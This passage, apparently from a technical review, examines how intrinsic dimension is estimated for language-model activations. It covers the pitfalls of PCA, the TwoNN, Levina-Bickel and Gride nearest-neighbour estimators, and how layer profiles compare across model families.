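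Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out the terms in which the same sample occurs twice. They tested the correction on a Llama 3 model with 483 sentences in each of nine languages, using the last token of each sentence. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low at every layer, but its profile across layers kept its overall shape. The uncorrected ratio from a small sample may therefore show where in the network the dimension peaks, but not how high the peak is.

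### A few very large values

Language models also produce "massive activations", which *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes as typically fewer than ten entries that are a few orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Centring removes such an entry if it has the same value in every vector of the cloud, but an entry that varies can dominate the spectrum. In a round cloud with 4,096 coordinates of variance 1, the participation ratio is 4,096. Giving one coordinate 50 times the standard deviation of the others lowers the ratio to about 7, while the 95% count falls only from 3,892 to 3,767.

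The large entries usually occur at particular tokens, especially the first one in the text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measured six models on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. In the middle layers, the length of the first token's vector rose by factors of 1,000 to 10,000, and the entropy of the spectrum fell sharply at the same depth. The paper proves that the largest squared singular value is at least the squared length of this vector, so when the vector is long enough, the other tokens barely affect the measure.

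An intervention by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues supports this explanation. When they removed what the per-token network in the first layer of LLaMA3 8B adds to the first token's vector, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Their calculation does not centre the data, but centring would not have solved the problem, because in a text of 500 tokens a single huge vector keeps about 99.8% of its length after centring.

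One token thus causes most of the apparent compression in the middle layers. In Chun and colleagues' clouds, which contain only last tokens, the dimension instead rises towards the middle layers and then falls. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) did centre its vectors, which came from Wikipedia text in batches of at least 4,096, and reports that the top component's share of variance peaks in the middle layers of decoders, the type of model that generates text. Outlier tokens may explain part of this peak if the batches contained them. Running PCA with and without the first token would settle the question for any particular study.

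### Clusters and model width

PCA can't distinguish a cloud that stretches along a line from two separate clumps. Suppose half the activations come from algebra problems and half from geometry problems, and each half forms a round cloud with variance 1 in 100 directions. If the centres are 20 units apart, the gap adds a variance of 100 along the line between them. Each clump alone has a participation ratio of 100, but the pooled data have a ratio of about 3.9, which is low only because they contain two topics. With more clumps, the gaps between their centres can span at most one direction fewer than the number of clumps, so a count of nine might mean that a benchmark has ten categories. Running PCA within each category as well as on the pooled data would reveal whether the categories are producing the low count.

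Differences in model width make counts harder to compare. In Razzhigaev and colleagues' sample, Bloom-560M has vectors of 1,024 numbers and Bloom-7B has vectors of 4,096. A wider model can have a longer tail of small components, which raises a 95% count but hardly affects a participation ratio, as the last column of the table shows. Dividing the count by the width is a flawed correction because, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows, one can widen a transformer without changing what it computes. The method maps the activations into a larger space and preserves the distances between them, so the number of components stays the same while the fraction of the width falls. A result such as "3% of the ambient dimension" therefore depends partly on how much unused space the model has.

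### Rotating the coordinates

The coordinates of an activation vector are partly arbitrary. *SliceGPT* (2024) proves that one can rotate a transformer's activations and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the outputs stay the same. Between layers, a typical model applies RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its length. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that rotation doesn't change the length, so the next set of weights can undo the rotation.

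This freedom is more limited in models that use LayerNorm, an older step that also subtracts the average of a vector's entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. A rotation must leave that direction unchanged unless the model is first rewritten in RMSNorm form. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), if those factors differ between coordinates and are not folded into the neighbouring weights, the only permitted changes are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Once the factors are folded in, full rotation is possible, and the rotated model computes the same function with different weights.

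A rotation changes the diagonal of the covariance matrix but not its spectrum. In the earlier example with two coordinates, turning the axes by 45° changes the diagonal from (5, 5) to (9, 1), while the eigenvalues remain 9 and 1. Threshold counts, the participation ratio and effective rank depend only on the spectrum, so rotation does not change them.

Parallel analysis also uses the diagonal. Karasan shows that shuffling the data gives a covariance matrix that, on average, keeps the original diagonal and has zeros everywhere else. With many samples, the method compares the top eigenvalue of 9 with a reference of about 5 for the first set of axes and keeps one component, but for the second set the reference is about 9 and it keeps none. For the 71-eigenvalue spectrum in a space of 71 dimensions, the count is 11 if the variance is spread evenly over the coordinates and zero if each coordinate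 lies along a principal component.

A different shuffle can't fix this, because Karasan proves that no reference built from the data alone can preserve every coordinate's set of values, remove the correlations and also turn consistently with the axes under every rotation. Random noise with the same total variance can meet the last two conditions but not the first.

To see how much this matters in practice, Karasan used five open-weight models with roughly 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters: three Qwen models, SmolLM2 and Pythia. The task was to judge whether a retrieved passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Parallel analysis selected the main directions of the passage's activations, and a score measured how much of the answer's activations lay in those directions. The passages came from financial filings, scientific papers, and questions that draw on several documents. Applying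 five rotations to each of the five models in all three domains gave 75 comparisons. On the few prompts checked, the rotated models chose the same output tokens as the originals.

In the median comparison, rotation changed the number of components for 79% of the passages. The changes were mostly small, with a median of 2 components on counts of about 39. Even so, 26% of the judgements about evidence flipped in the median comparison. A researcher could accept this error in a rough estimate of dimension, but not in a count used to make decisions.

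This main experiment rescaled every coordinate to the same variance before the analysis. Rescaling also depends on the axes and can change the spectrum itself, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the shuffled reference. The control with 1,141 changed counts in 1,200 passages does isolate it, because that control left out the rescaling and the spectrum stayed the same apart from rounding error. It used one rotation for each of the four RMSNorm models.

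Rescaling may also explain why, in the main results, rotation lowered the count about four times as often as it raised it. Karasan attributes the fall to rotations that spread variance more evenly over the coordinates, but in Karasan's theorem an even spread allows more components. Rescaling may instead shrink a few very large coordinates in the original model. Once a rotation had spread their variance over all the coordinates, rescaling could no longer shrink it, and a dominant component would remain, leaving less variance for the others.

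Nearest-neighbour estimates and counts at a fixed share of variance, such as Anderson's, don't have this problem as long as the study only centres its data. The problem returns if researchers rescale each coordinate before running PCA, as many do to control very large values. In the two-coordinate example, rescaling gives a participation ratio of about 1.2 with the first set of axes, but with the second set it makes the same cloud round and the ratio 2.

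## Estimating intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

PCA counts straight directions, so it can assign many dimensions to a curved surface that needs only a few coordinates. Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid this by working in small neighbourhoods, where a smoothly curved surface is almost flat. They infer the dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Studies of language models mostly use the nearest-neighbour estimators TwoNN, Levina-Bickel maximum likelihood and Gride.

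### TwoNN

Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from an activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the data around the activation are scattered evenly over a flat d-dimensional surface, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂ centred on the activation. The volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the chance that r₁ is less than half of r₂ is 1/2^d. That is 25% in two dimensions and about one in a million in 20.

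The same reasoning works for any ratio. If μ = r₂/r₁, the probability that the ratio is at most μ is

F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

The formula does not include the data's density, because increasing the density shrinks both distances by the same factor. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN and derived this formula from the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours.

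It follows that ln μ has an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The estimate of d is therefore the number of points divided by the sum of their log ratios:

d ≈ N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

For example, suppose five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08. Their logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.020, 0.182 and 0.077, which add up to 0.423, so the estimated dimension is 5/0.423, or about 12. The standard error is roughly d/√N, which is 5 for these five points and would be 0.3 for 1,500 points with the same estimate. This formula gives slightly too small an error, because two points that are each other's nearest neighbour share a distance, so their ratios are not independent.

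A few large ratios can dominate the sum. In the example, the ratio of 1.20 contributes 43% of it. Facco and colleagues therefore use a version that can leave out the largest ratios. They sort the ratios, estimate F from each one's rank, plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope of this line is d. Dropping the largest tenth of the ratios does not change the ranks of the others. With the five ratios above, fitting the line to the lowest four gives a d of about 14.

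Facco and colleagues tested the effect of discarding the largest ratios on 2,500 points from each of several known shapes. For a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the estimate was 2.01 with or without them. For a 20-dimensional cloud in which a few points lie very far out, it was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the top tenth. Two studies using TwoNN can therefore get different results from the same activations if they discard different fractions of the ratios, and the difference will be largest when the data contain outliers.

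### Using more neighbours

The Levina-Bickel estimator extends the argument to k neighbours. If T_k is the distance to the k-th neighbour, the k − 1 closer ones are spread evenly through a ball of that radius. The maximum likelihood estimate at a point x is

d(x) = (k − 1) / [ln(T_k/T₁) + ln(T_k/T₂) + … + ln(T_k/T_{k−1})]

With k = 2, this is 1/ln μ, the TwoNN calculation for a single point. A larger k makes the estimate at each point less noisy, but the assumptions have to hold over a larger neighbourhood.

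A researcher also has to combine the estimates from all the points, and the method matters when k is small. In the five-point example, the estimates are about 20, 10, 50, 5 and 13, and their average is 20. MacKay and Ghahramani recommended averaging the inverses instead and then inverting the result, which gives 12 again. With k = 2, the plain average does not converge as the sample grows, because ratios very close to 1 produce enormous estimates.

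Gride compares neighbours further out, such as the 32nd and the 64th. A ball that holds twice as many points should have twice the volume, so

(r₆₄/r₃₂)^d ≈ 2, or d ≈ ln 2 / ln(r₆₄/r₃₂)

If the 32nd neighbour is 10 units away and the 64th is 10.4 units away, the dimension is about 18. The full estimator, Gride, fits the exact distribution of the ratio between these two distances to all the points at once. When it compares the first two neighbours, it is the same as TwoNN. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) introduced Gride in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. They say it is more robust to noisy measurements than TwoNN and can show how the dimension changes with distance.

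### Where the assumptions fail

All three estimators assume that the density is constant within each neighbourhood, though it can differ between neighbourhoods. TwoNN needs constant density only as far as the second neighbour, and this assumption becomes safer as the sample grows. When Facco and colleagues increased their samples from 20 to 25,000 points, the estimates for several shapes approached the true dimension, faster in two dimensions than in ten.

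The assumption fails at the edge of a point cloud. A ball around a point near the edge extends into empty space, so as the ball grows, it gains fewer new points than r^d predicts and the estimate is too low. Edges have little effect in two or three dimensions, but in a 20-dimensional ball, 88% of the volume lies in the outer tenth of the radius, so most points are near the edge.

The surface must also be nearly flat over the same distances, which was not true of the closed curve with only 20 points. The points should be independent draws, but tokens from the same answer depend on each other. The measurements should also contain little noise, because noise in many directions adds dimensions.

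Comparing two estimators is a weak test of these assumptions, because both rely on them. Janapati and Ji compared TwoNN with Levina-Bickel at k = 50 across all their models, datasets, layers and training methods, and found a correlation of 0.7. They regard this as a sanity check and note that nobody can know the true dimension of the activations. At that correlation, each estimate accounts for only about half of the variance in the other. Correlation also does not measure whether the estimates are similar in size, so it would be perfect even if one were always double the other. Some of the disagreement may arise because Levina-Bickel used neighbours out to the 50th, and so covered larger distances than TwoNN, which uses only the nearest two.

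Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, chose Levina-Bickel over TwoNN for GPT-2's hidden states because it is more robust in high dimensions. The study takes the median over several random subsamples to reduce random variation, but still treats the results only as a "coarse proxy" for the complexity of the text. The median does not remove errors that all the subsamples share, such as edge effects.

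### The estimate depends on distance

A surface can have different dimensions at different scales. A sheet of paper is two-dimensional to someone holding it and three-dimensional under a microscope. Facco and colleagues constructed a similar case, a plane of 50,000 points with a little noise in 20 other directions. When they ran TwoNN on about 1,000 of the points, the estimate was 2. With more points, the distances between neighbours shrank to about the size of the noise, and the estimate rose. With very few points, it fell towards 1, because two points always lie on a line.

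The low and high estimates are both correct at their own distances, so the researcher has to decide which distances matter. Facco and colleagues illustrate this with a molecule. In principle, each atom can move in three directions, but most of these movements are tiny because neighbouring atoms block them. An estimator with unlimited data would count every direction, but they consider that number irrelevant in practice and want the number of "soft" directions, in which the molecule moves a lot.

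To find it, they estimate the dimension from random subsamples of different sizes and look for a plateau, a range of sizes over which the estimate stays the same. In 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2, the plateau lay between 300 and 500 images, at a dimension of 13.4. Using all the images would have given a higher estimate because of noise. Simulated shapes of an RNA molecule showed no clear plateau. The estimate was still rising slowly at 9,512 shapes, where it was about 9.5 or 8.5 depending on the definition of distance between them.

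Gride can examine different distances without discarding data. In a sample of 10,000 points, the 32nd neighbour is about as far away as the nearest neighbour would be in a subsample of 312. In high dimensions, however, neither Gride nor subsampling covers a wide range of distances. The 64th neighbour is typically 8 times as far away as the first in two dimensions, but only 1.23 times as far in 20. Covering a tenfold range in 20 dimensions would take 10²⁰ times as many points. A Gride estimate that stays constant from the first neighbour to the 64th therefore shows a plateau in two dimensions, but in 20 it shows only that the estimate is stable over a 23% change in distance. Researchers are still working on how to choose the neighbourhood, for example in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026).

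### Checking against known shapes

Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and Levina-Bickel (with k = 20) on data of known dimension. They drew 5,000 points uniformly from solid balls of various dimensions, with 20 samples for each dimension. Both estimates were too low, and the shortfall grew sharply with the true dimension. Other values of k did not remove it. When they placed a 50-dimensional ball in spaces of different dimensions, the estimates hardly changed, so the error depends on the dimension of the data and not on the number of coordinates.

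Nearest-neighbour estimators have long been known to underestimate small dimensions by a modest amount, so many studies describe their estimates as lower bounds. Facco and colleagues instead report that TwoNN overestimates the dimension of Gaussian clouds and sharp-edged cubes in tests of up to 20 dimensions. In high dimensions, the evidence favours underestimation. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) also finds that TwoNN underestimates the dimension of synthetic data.

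A rough calculation shows the size of the error. The table gives approximate TwoNN estimates for 5,000 points from each of four Gaussian clouds, calculated from how many points lie within a given distance of a typical point. The first three clouds have the same variance in every direction. The last has the uneven spectrum used earlier to compare PCA measures, with one eigenvalue of 50, ten of 2 and sixty of 0.5.

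| Cloud | True dimension | Components for 95% of the variance | Approximate TwoNN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Round | 50 | 48 | 35 |
| Round | 100 | 95 | 50 |
| Uneven | 71 | 61 | 35 |

With 5,000 points, the sampling error is less than one dimension in every row, so an estimate can have a narrow margin of error and still be only half the true value.

For activations, the synthetic check should match the study's own conditions. A researcher with 1,500 activations would generate 1,500 points from surfaces of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 dimensions, run the same estimator with the same settings, and see which dimension reproduces the estimate from the model. If the activations came from 50 answers of 30 tokens each, the synthetic data should have the same grouping. The answer also depends on the shape. In the table, an estimate of 35 could come from a round cloud of 50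 dimensions or an uneven one of 71. The check should therefore cover several shapes, including curved and noisy ones, and report a range of dimensions.

### Can the dimension rise from layer to layer?

A consistent error would matter less if researchers only compared layers, because the layer profile would still peak in the right place even if every estimate were 40% too low. However, the estimates rise over the early layers, and Schulte and Rügamer prove that the pointwise dimension cannot rise if each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor.

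Most parts of a neural network satisfy this condition, including linear layers, convolutions, normalisation and the additions that form the residual stream. Standard attention has no single limit L for all inputs, but it has one if the inputs stay within a bounded region. The result also holds if the data lie on several separate surfaces, because the pointwise dimension is defined around each point. To rule out mixing as the cause of the rise, Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension for one category of images at a time in ResNet-34, an image classifier, and found that the estimates still rose.

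Their estimates for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B also rise. They made these estimates from the last tokens of 10,000 prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They ran Gride six times, comparing the first neighbour with the second, the second with the fourth, and so on up to the 32nd with the 64th, and averaged the results.

The estimates rise over the early layers because the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which moves the ratios between them towards 1. These distances grow in step with the activations' distance from the origin. The number of coordinates can't explain the growth, because each vector has 4,096 at every layer. The angles between activations can't explain it either, because their average cosine similarity changes little between layers, staying at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia.

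This growth cannot be the whole explanation, because multiplying every activation by 3 triples all the distances but leaves their ratios, and therefore the estimates, unchanged. The ratios shrink only if the activations gain new differences that affect near and far neighbours alike. Suppose a point has neighbours 10 and 11 units away, and the next layer adds variation in many new directions, which increases every squared distance by about 200. The distances become √300 = 17.3 and √321 = 17.9. The ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.03, and the estimate from this single point rises from about 10 to 30. We would expect this if the last token's activation picks up information about each prompt as it passes through the layers.

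### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is correct, but it concerns distances that shrink to zero, while every published estimate uses the distances between sampled points. For example, TwoNN gives about 2 for 1,000 points from a plane one unit across with noise of size 0.0001 in 20 other directions. If a layer multiplies the noise by 1,000 and leaves the plane alone, the estimate rises to well over ten. The pointwise dimension is 22 before and after, but the rise reflects a real change because directions that were negligible now matter. The theorem doesn't rule out this rise because its proof compares each output distance with an input distance 1,000 times smaller, and the sample contains almost no pairs that close.

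Schulte and Rügamer do not address this point. In their appendix, they show that the estimators converge to the pointwise dimension as the sample grows without limit and the neighbourhoods shrink to nothing, but they do not analyse neighbourhoods of a fixed size. Their argument refutes the claim that a layer profile tracks the pointwise dimension. It leaves open the weaker claim that the profile tracks the number of directions that matter at the distances between the sampled points, the quantity Facco and colleagues set out to measure. Researchers who make the weaker claim have to specify which distances they mean and whether those distances change from layer to layer.

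Another problem, raised earlier, is that the theorem does not limit the dimension of the last token's activation taken alone. If every prompt ends in "Answer:", then before the first layer the last token's vector is the same for every prompt, so its intrinsic dimension starts at zero and can rise once attention brings in the rest of the prompt.

Schulte and Rügamer give the last token's dependence on earlier tokens as a reason for recording its activation, but they do not reconcile this dependence with their theorem. The same problem affects their work on vision transformers, where they record a summary token that starts out identical for every image. It also affects their suggestion that any reliable estimator should show no rise in dimension across layers, because that test could reject an accurate estimator when applied to last tokens.

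A direct test for language models would treat the whole prompt as one point. With prompts cut to 20 tokens, each layer of Llama-3.1-8B would give a vector of 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers per prompt, and the theorem would apply to that vector. If the estimated dimension still rose over the early layers, the rise could not be explained by measuring only the last token.

Schulte and Rügamer do fully address the discreteness of text. As explained earlier, the pointwise dimension is zero for a model with a limit on prompt length, and they prove that it is also zero when prompts can have any finite length. Each possible activation has positive probability, so any ball around it, however small, contains at least that share of the data. They argue that images are different because one can blend smoothly between two images but not between two words, and they regard the finite precision of digital images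 as a technical detail.

This result weakens the contradiction it accompanies. If the true dimension is zero at every layer, a flat profile of 20 is as wrong as one that rises from 10 to 30, so the early rise is no longer special evidence against the estimators. The zero dimension also doesn't affect the distances that studies measure. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, roughly that of Llama-3.1, there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible prompts of 50 tokens. A sample of 10,000 is far too sparse to distinguish this finite set from a continuous surface, so an estimator would return similar numbers for either.

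### Dimension or spread of variance?

Schulte and Rügamer interpret the layer profiles differently. At each layer, they centre the activations and compute the entropy of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of the matrix's effective rank. In the three language models, this entropy rises strongly over the early layers and falls later, much as the Gride estimate does. They find a similar match in convolutional networks and vision transformers. They conclude that the dimension estimates probably reflect how evenly the variance is spread across directions, rather than the dimension of a manifold.

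The two curves resemble each other in many architectures, but Schulte and Rügamer leave a formal explanation to future work. The two quantities could rise and fall together because both respond to something else, such as the information that reaches the last token. The proposal also fits the noisy-plane example, where multiplying the noise by 1,000 raises both the TwoNN estimate and the spread of variance. In that example, saying that more directions matter at this distance is nearly the same as saying that the variance is more evenly spread.

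Hadfield gives a partial explanation for Gaussian clouds. If the variance along component i is vᵢ, the squared distance between two random points is twice a weighted sum of squared normal variables, with the vᵢ as weights. Patnaik's approximation replaces this sum with a scaled chi-squared variable that has the same mean and variance. Its number of degrees of freedom, ν, is the participation ratio. Under this approximation, the share of points within a small distance r grows like r^ν, so TwoNN should return about the participation ratio.

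The approximation is poor when one component dominates. For the uneven cloud in the table, the participation ratio is 3.9, while TwoNN gives about 35. Patnaik's approximation describes typical pairs of points, whose distance depends mostly on the dominant component. TwoNN uses only the closest pairs, which are close partly because they have similar positions along the dominant component, so their distance depends mostly on the other 70. Hadfield's final definition of the "Patnaik-Pearson dimension" applies the participation ratio formula to singular values instead of variances. That gives about 40 for the uneven cloud, which is closer to TwoNN's estimate, but the derivation does not justify the change. Hadfield also reports a two-dimensional cloud for which this measure gives 1.5 and TwoNN gives 1.9, and suggests that this measure describes the cloud as a whole and TwoNN describes its local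 structure.

So the spectrum does influence a nearest-neighbour estimate, but no single summary of the spectrum can stand in for it. The more reliable approach is to simulate a cloud with the same spectrum and measure it:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the activations at one layer.
2. Draw the same number of points from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance.
3. Run the same estimator, with the same settings, on both clouds.
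4. Repeat the draw several times to see how much the simulated estimate varies.

The simulated cloud is flat, and its principal components and variances match those of the activations. If both clouds give an estimate of 35, the spectrum alone explains the estimate, which is then no evidence of a curved surface, even if PCA needs 61 components to reach 95% of the variance, as it does for the uneven cloud. If the activations give 12 and the simulated cloud gives 35, the activations have structure that the covariance matrix does not capture.

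That structure could be a curved surface, but tight clusters of activations, one for each final word or each question, would also make neighbours closer than in a Gaussian cloud. Many outliers would have the same effect. A variant of the check can help with outliers by expressing each activation in terms of the principal components, then shuffling the values of each component across activations. This keeps each component's distribution, including outliers, but removes the relationships between components that a curved surface or clusters would create. To separate clusters from curvature, a researcher would have to repeat the check within each cluster.

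With a small sample, the check is more likely to miss a real surface than to detect one that isn't there. As with PCA, too few activations make the variance look more concentrated than it is. The simulated cloud then tends to give too low an estimate, which makes it harder for the estimate from the activations to fall clearly below it.

Running the check at every layer would also test Schulte and Rügamer's proposal more strictly than comparing an estimate with an entropy, because it would compare two profiles in the same units. If the simulated profile had the same rise, peak and height as the real one, changes in the spectrum would be enough to explain the layer profile. If the real profile stayed well below the simulated one in the middle layers, the activations there would have low-dimensional structure that their variances cannot explain.

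## Do estimates agree across model families and sizes?

Studies that compare models mostly find that the estimated dimension rises and then falls across layers, though one finds that it falls from the early layers onward. They agree less on its value, with peaks from about 14 to 32. Two models' estimates can rise and fall at similar depths and still differ at every layer.

### A rise and then a fall

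In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) found an early rise and fall in intrinsic dimension in transformers that process proteins and images. ESM-2 models process a protein as a sequence of amino acids and learn to fill in hidden ones. Image GPT models process an image as a sequence of colours and learn to predict the next one. Valeriani and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the whole sequence to get one vector per protein or image, then ran TwoNN on 25,299 proteins and 90,000 images.

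In ESM-2, the estimated dimension peaks in the first third of the network, at about 20, 25 and 32 for models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then drops to a plateau between 5 and 7 and rises again near the output, where the model predicts the masked amino acids. In Image GPT, the dimension peaks at about 25, 28 and 32 for the three models, from smallest to largest, then falls to about 22. The two larger models then have a second, lower peak. In both families, the first peak grows with model size but the low values after it hardly change, even though the ESM-2 vectors grow from 480 numbers to 2,560.

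An earlier estimate made without a neural network gives the plateau some support. Facco and others compared protein sequences directly and estimated a dimension of 6 to 12. Valeriani and colleagues call the match remarkable, although the two ranges overlap only between 6 and 7. None of the language-model studies below has a comparable estimate made without the network.

Cheng and colleagues (2025) identified a phase of high dimension in language models which, according to the summary in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, predicts how well a model generalises. That paper's own estimates rise and then fall across the layers of 28 open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. Mabrok finds the same pattern in six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, using the activations of about 1,800 tokens of Wikipedia text at each layer. Mabrok calls this profile an hourglass, although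 the estimates are highest in the middle.

*Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports TwoNN estimates for every layer of two mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through a few of many small networks instead of one large one. In the 12-layer model with 3.4 billion parameters, the estimate rises from 2.1 after the first layer to 14.1 after the seventh, then falls to 10.0. In the 16-layer model with 8 billion parameters, it rises from 2.1 to 15.0 after the ninth layer, then falls to 10.4. The estimates peak at similar relative depths, 58% and 56% of the way through the networks.

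### How similar are the shapes?

The dimension rises and then falls in all of these models, but the position of the peak and the size of the fall vary. The peak comes in the first third of ESM-2's layers but past the halfway point in Wang and colleagues' models. The dimension falls from its peak by about 80% in the largest ESM-2 model and by about 30% in Wang and colleagues' models. In Mabrok's six models, the maximum likelihood estimate at the last layer is 36 to 53% below the peak.

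The studies also measured different vectors, so the peaks they both found are in different quantities. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* found its clearest peaks in the output of the per-token networks, while Mabrok measured the residual stream.

It is also unclear what the peak means. The main text of *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* describes it as a marker of decision-making that appears only when a model's accuracy rises well above chance. But the appendix reports the peak in all experiments on real-world datasets, including those with four sizes of GPT-2 that score 21 to 25% on four-option science questions, where guessing would give 25%. If the appendix is right, a model can show the peak without being able to do the task. In the larger Pythia models, accuracy on arithmetic problems starts to rise where the dimension of the residual stream reaches a low,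 not after a peak.

There is better evidence that models learn the profile during training. Valeriani and colleagues found that Image GPT's profile is flat before training and develops its first peak early in training. The Pythia models also develop their hump as they train, so the transformer architecture alone does not produce the shape. Wang and colleagues tracked a separate 8-billion-parameter model and found that its profile already had a rise and fall after only 2,000 training steps.

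Wang and colleagues also used the profile to design models. They gave larger experts to the deeper layers, where the estimates were higher, and smaller ones to the first few layers, while keeping the computation in each layer nearly constant. Over three training runs, average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 52.0% for the smaller model and 56.9% for the larger, compared with 51.4% and 56.0% for the best designs with experts of the same size in every layer. This supports the profile's shape but not the values of the estimates, because the design uses only their order. It also doesn't show that dimension is the reason for the improvement, because a rule that simply gave less capacity to the first four or five layers would produce the same models.

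### Do the numbers agree?

The table lists the main estimates, including those of Ma and colleagues, who report the fall from the early layers. The last column shows which comparisons use the same data and method.

| Study | Models | One point in the cloud | Estimator | Estimated dimension | Like for like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues, proteins | ESM-2, three sizes | Average over one protein | TwoNN | Peaks of about 20, 25 and 32; plateau of 5 to 7 | Yes, between sizes |
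| Valeriani and colleagues, images | Image GPT, three sizes | Average over one image | TwoNN | Peaks of about 25, 28 and 32; minimum of about 22 | Yes, between sizes |
| *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* | 28 models from several families | Last token of one question | Mainly Gride, 20th and 40th neighbours | About 5 to 37 over all layers and datasets | Yes, between models on one dataset |
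| Mabrok | Six models from three families | One token of Wikipedia text | TwoNN | Peaks of 19.2 to 22.1 | Nearly, between models; tokenisers differ |
| Mabrok | The same six | The same tokens | Maximum likelihood | Peaks of 23.1 to 29.8 | Nearly, between models; tokenisers differ |
| Wang and colleagues | Two mixtures of experts | One token of held-out text | TwoNN, largest tenth of ratios dropped | Peaks of 14.1 and 15.0 | Yes, between sizes |
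| Ma and colleagues | Qwen and Gemma 3 models | One token of one generated answer | TLE, 20 neighbours | Often below 10 in deep layers | No, since each model writes its own text |

Only Mabrok's two rows, which compare estimators on the same vectors, are directly comparable. Across studies, the closest match is between the TwoNN estimates from Mabrok and from Wang and colleagues, since both use single tokens of running text. Mabrok's estimates peak at about 20, and Wang and colleagues' peak at about 15. Wang and colleagues dropped the largest distance ratios, which usually raises an estimate, so this can't explain why theirs are lower. They also used 5,000 tokens, while Mabrok used 1,800. A larger sample repeats each word more often, which brings neighbours closer together and may lower the estimate. The text and the architectures differ too.

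In Mabrok's study, the TwoNN peaks of the six models lie within 2.9 dimensions of each other, although the vectors range from 768 to 2,048 numbers. Switching from TwoNN to maximum likelihood raises every model's peak by more than that, by 3.9 to 8.2 dimensions. Mabrok attributes the higher values to a known bias of maximum likelihood in small samples. One source of such a bias is averaging the estimates from individual points, which under ideal conditions inflates the result by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2), or 12.5% with k = 10 neighbours. Averaging cannot explain the whole gap between the estimators, because this factor is the same for every model, while the gap is 20 to 28% for the three small models and 34 to 39% for the three large ones.

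The choice of estimator also affects how much dimension appears to grow with model size. Between the small and large model in each of Mabrok's families, the TwoNN peak rises by 0.15 to 0.4 dimensions per doubling of parameters, while the maximum likelihood peak rises by 1.1 to 1.2. Valeriani and colleagues' TwoNN peaks for ESM-2 rise by about 1.9 per doubling. Mabrok's conclusion that the peak is remarkably consistent across scales is based on TwoNN estimates and a limited range of sizes. Mabrok describes the range as two orders of magnitude, but the largest model has only about 12 times as many parameters as the smallest.

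Nearest-neighbour estimators can also make models look more alike than they are, because these estimators underestimate the dimension by more as the true dimension grows. The true dimensions could therefore vary more than the estimates do, especially if the true values are well above 20.

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* gives a broader comparison at the last layer. For 19 models answering the same science questions, the estimated dimension ranges from 12.7 to 19.5, while the width of the vectors ranges from 768 to 5,120, so the dimension does not grow in proportion to the width. The models agree less on other datasets. For example, the estimates range from 9.4 to 23.4 when the models label film reviews as positive or negative.

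The lowest of these values comes from the version of Llama 3 8B that Meta trained further to follow instructions. The original Llama 3 8B has an estimate of 18.6 on the same reviews, about twice as high. The two models have the same architecture, size and initial training, so further training can change the dimension as much as switching to another family does. It doesn't always lower the estimate. The chat version of Llama 2 7B has a slightly higher estimate than the original on these reviews, 15.5 against 13.5.

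The study also claims that larger models tend to have a lower dimension at the last layer, but its tables don't support this within model families. From the smallest to the largest GPT-2 model, the estimate rises on all nine datasets in the tables. It rises on seven of the nine from GPT-Neo 125M to 2.7B, and on six from Llama 2 7B to 13B. The claim may hold across the whole set of models because the larger ones are also newer and more often instruction-tuned, not because of their size.

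Estimates also change during training. Wang and colleagues found a peak 0.9 dimensions higher in their larger model than in their smaller one. In their separate series of checkpoints from a single 8-billion-parameter model, the peak was 13.0 after 2,000 steps, 14.3 after 4,000 and 12.8 after 20,000. The peak varied more during that model's training than between the two finished models, so comparisons of size should use models at a similar stage of training.

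### Why one study finds a fall

Ma and colleagues report that the dimension drops quickly over the early layers and then levels off. They tested Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and versions of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts came from the "Other" section of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

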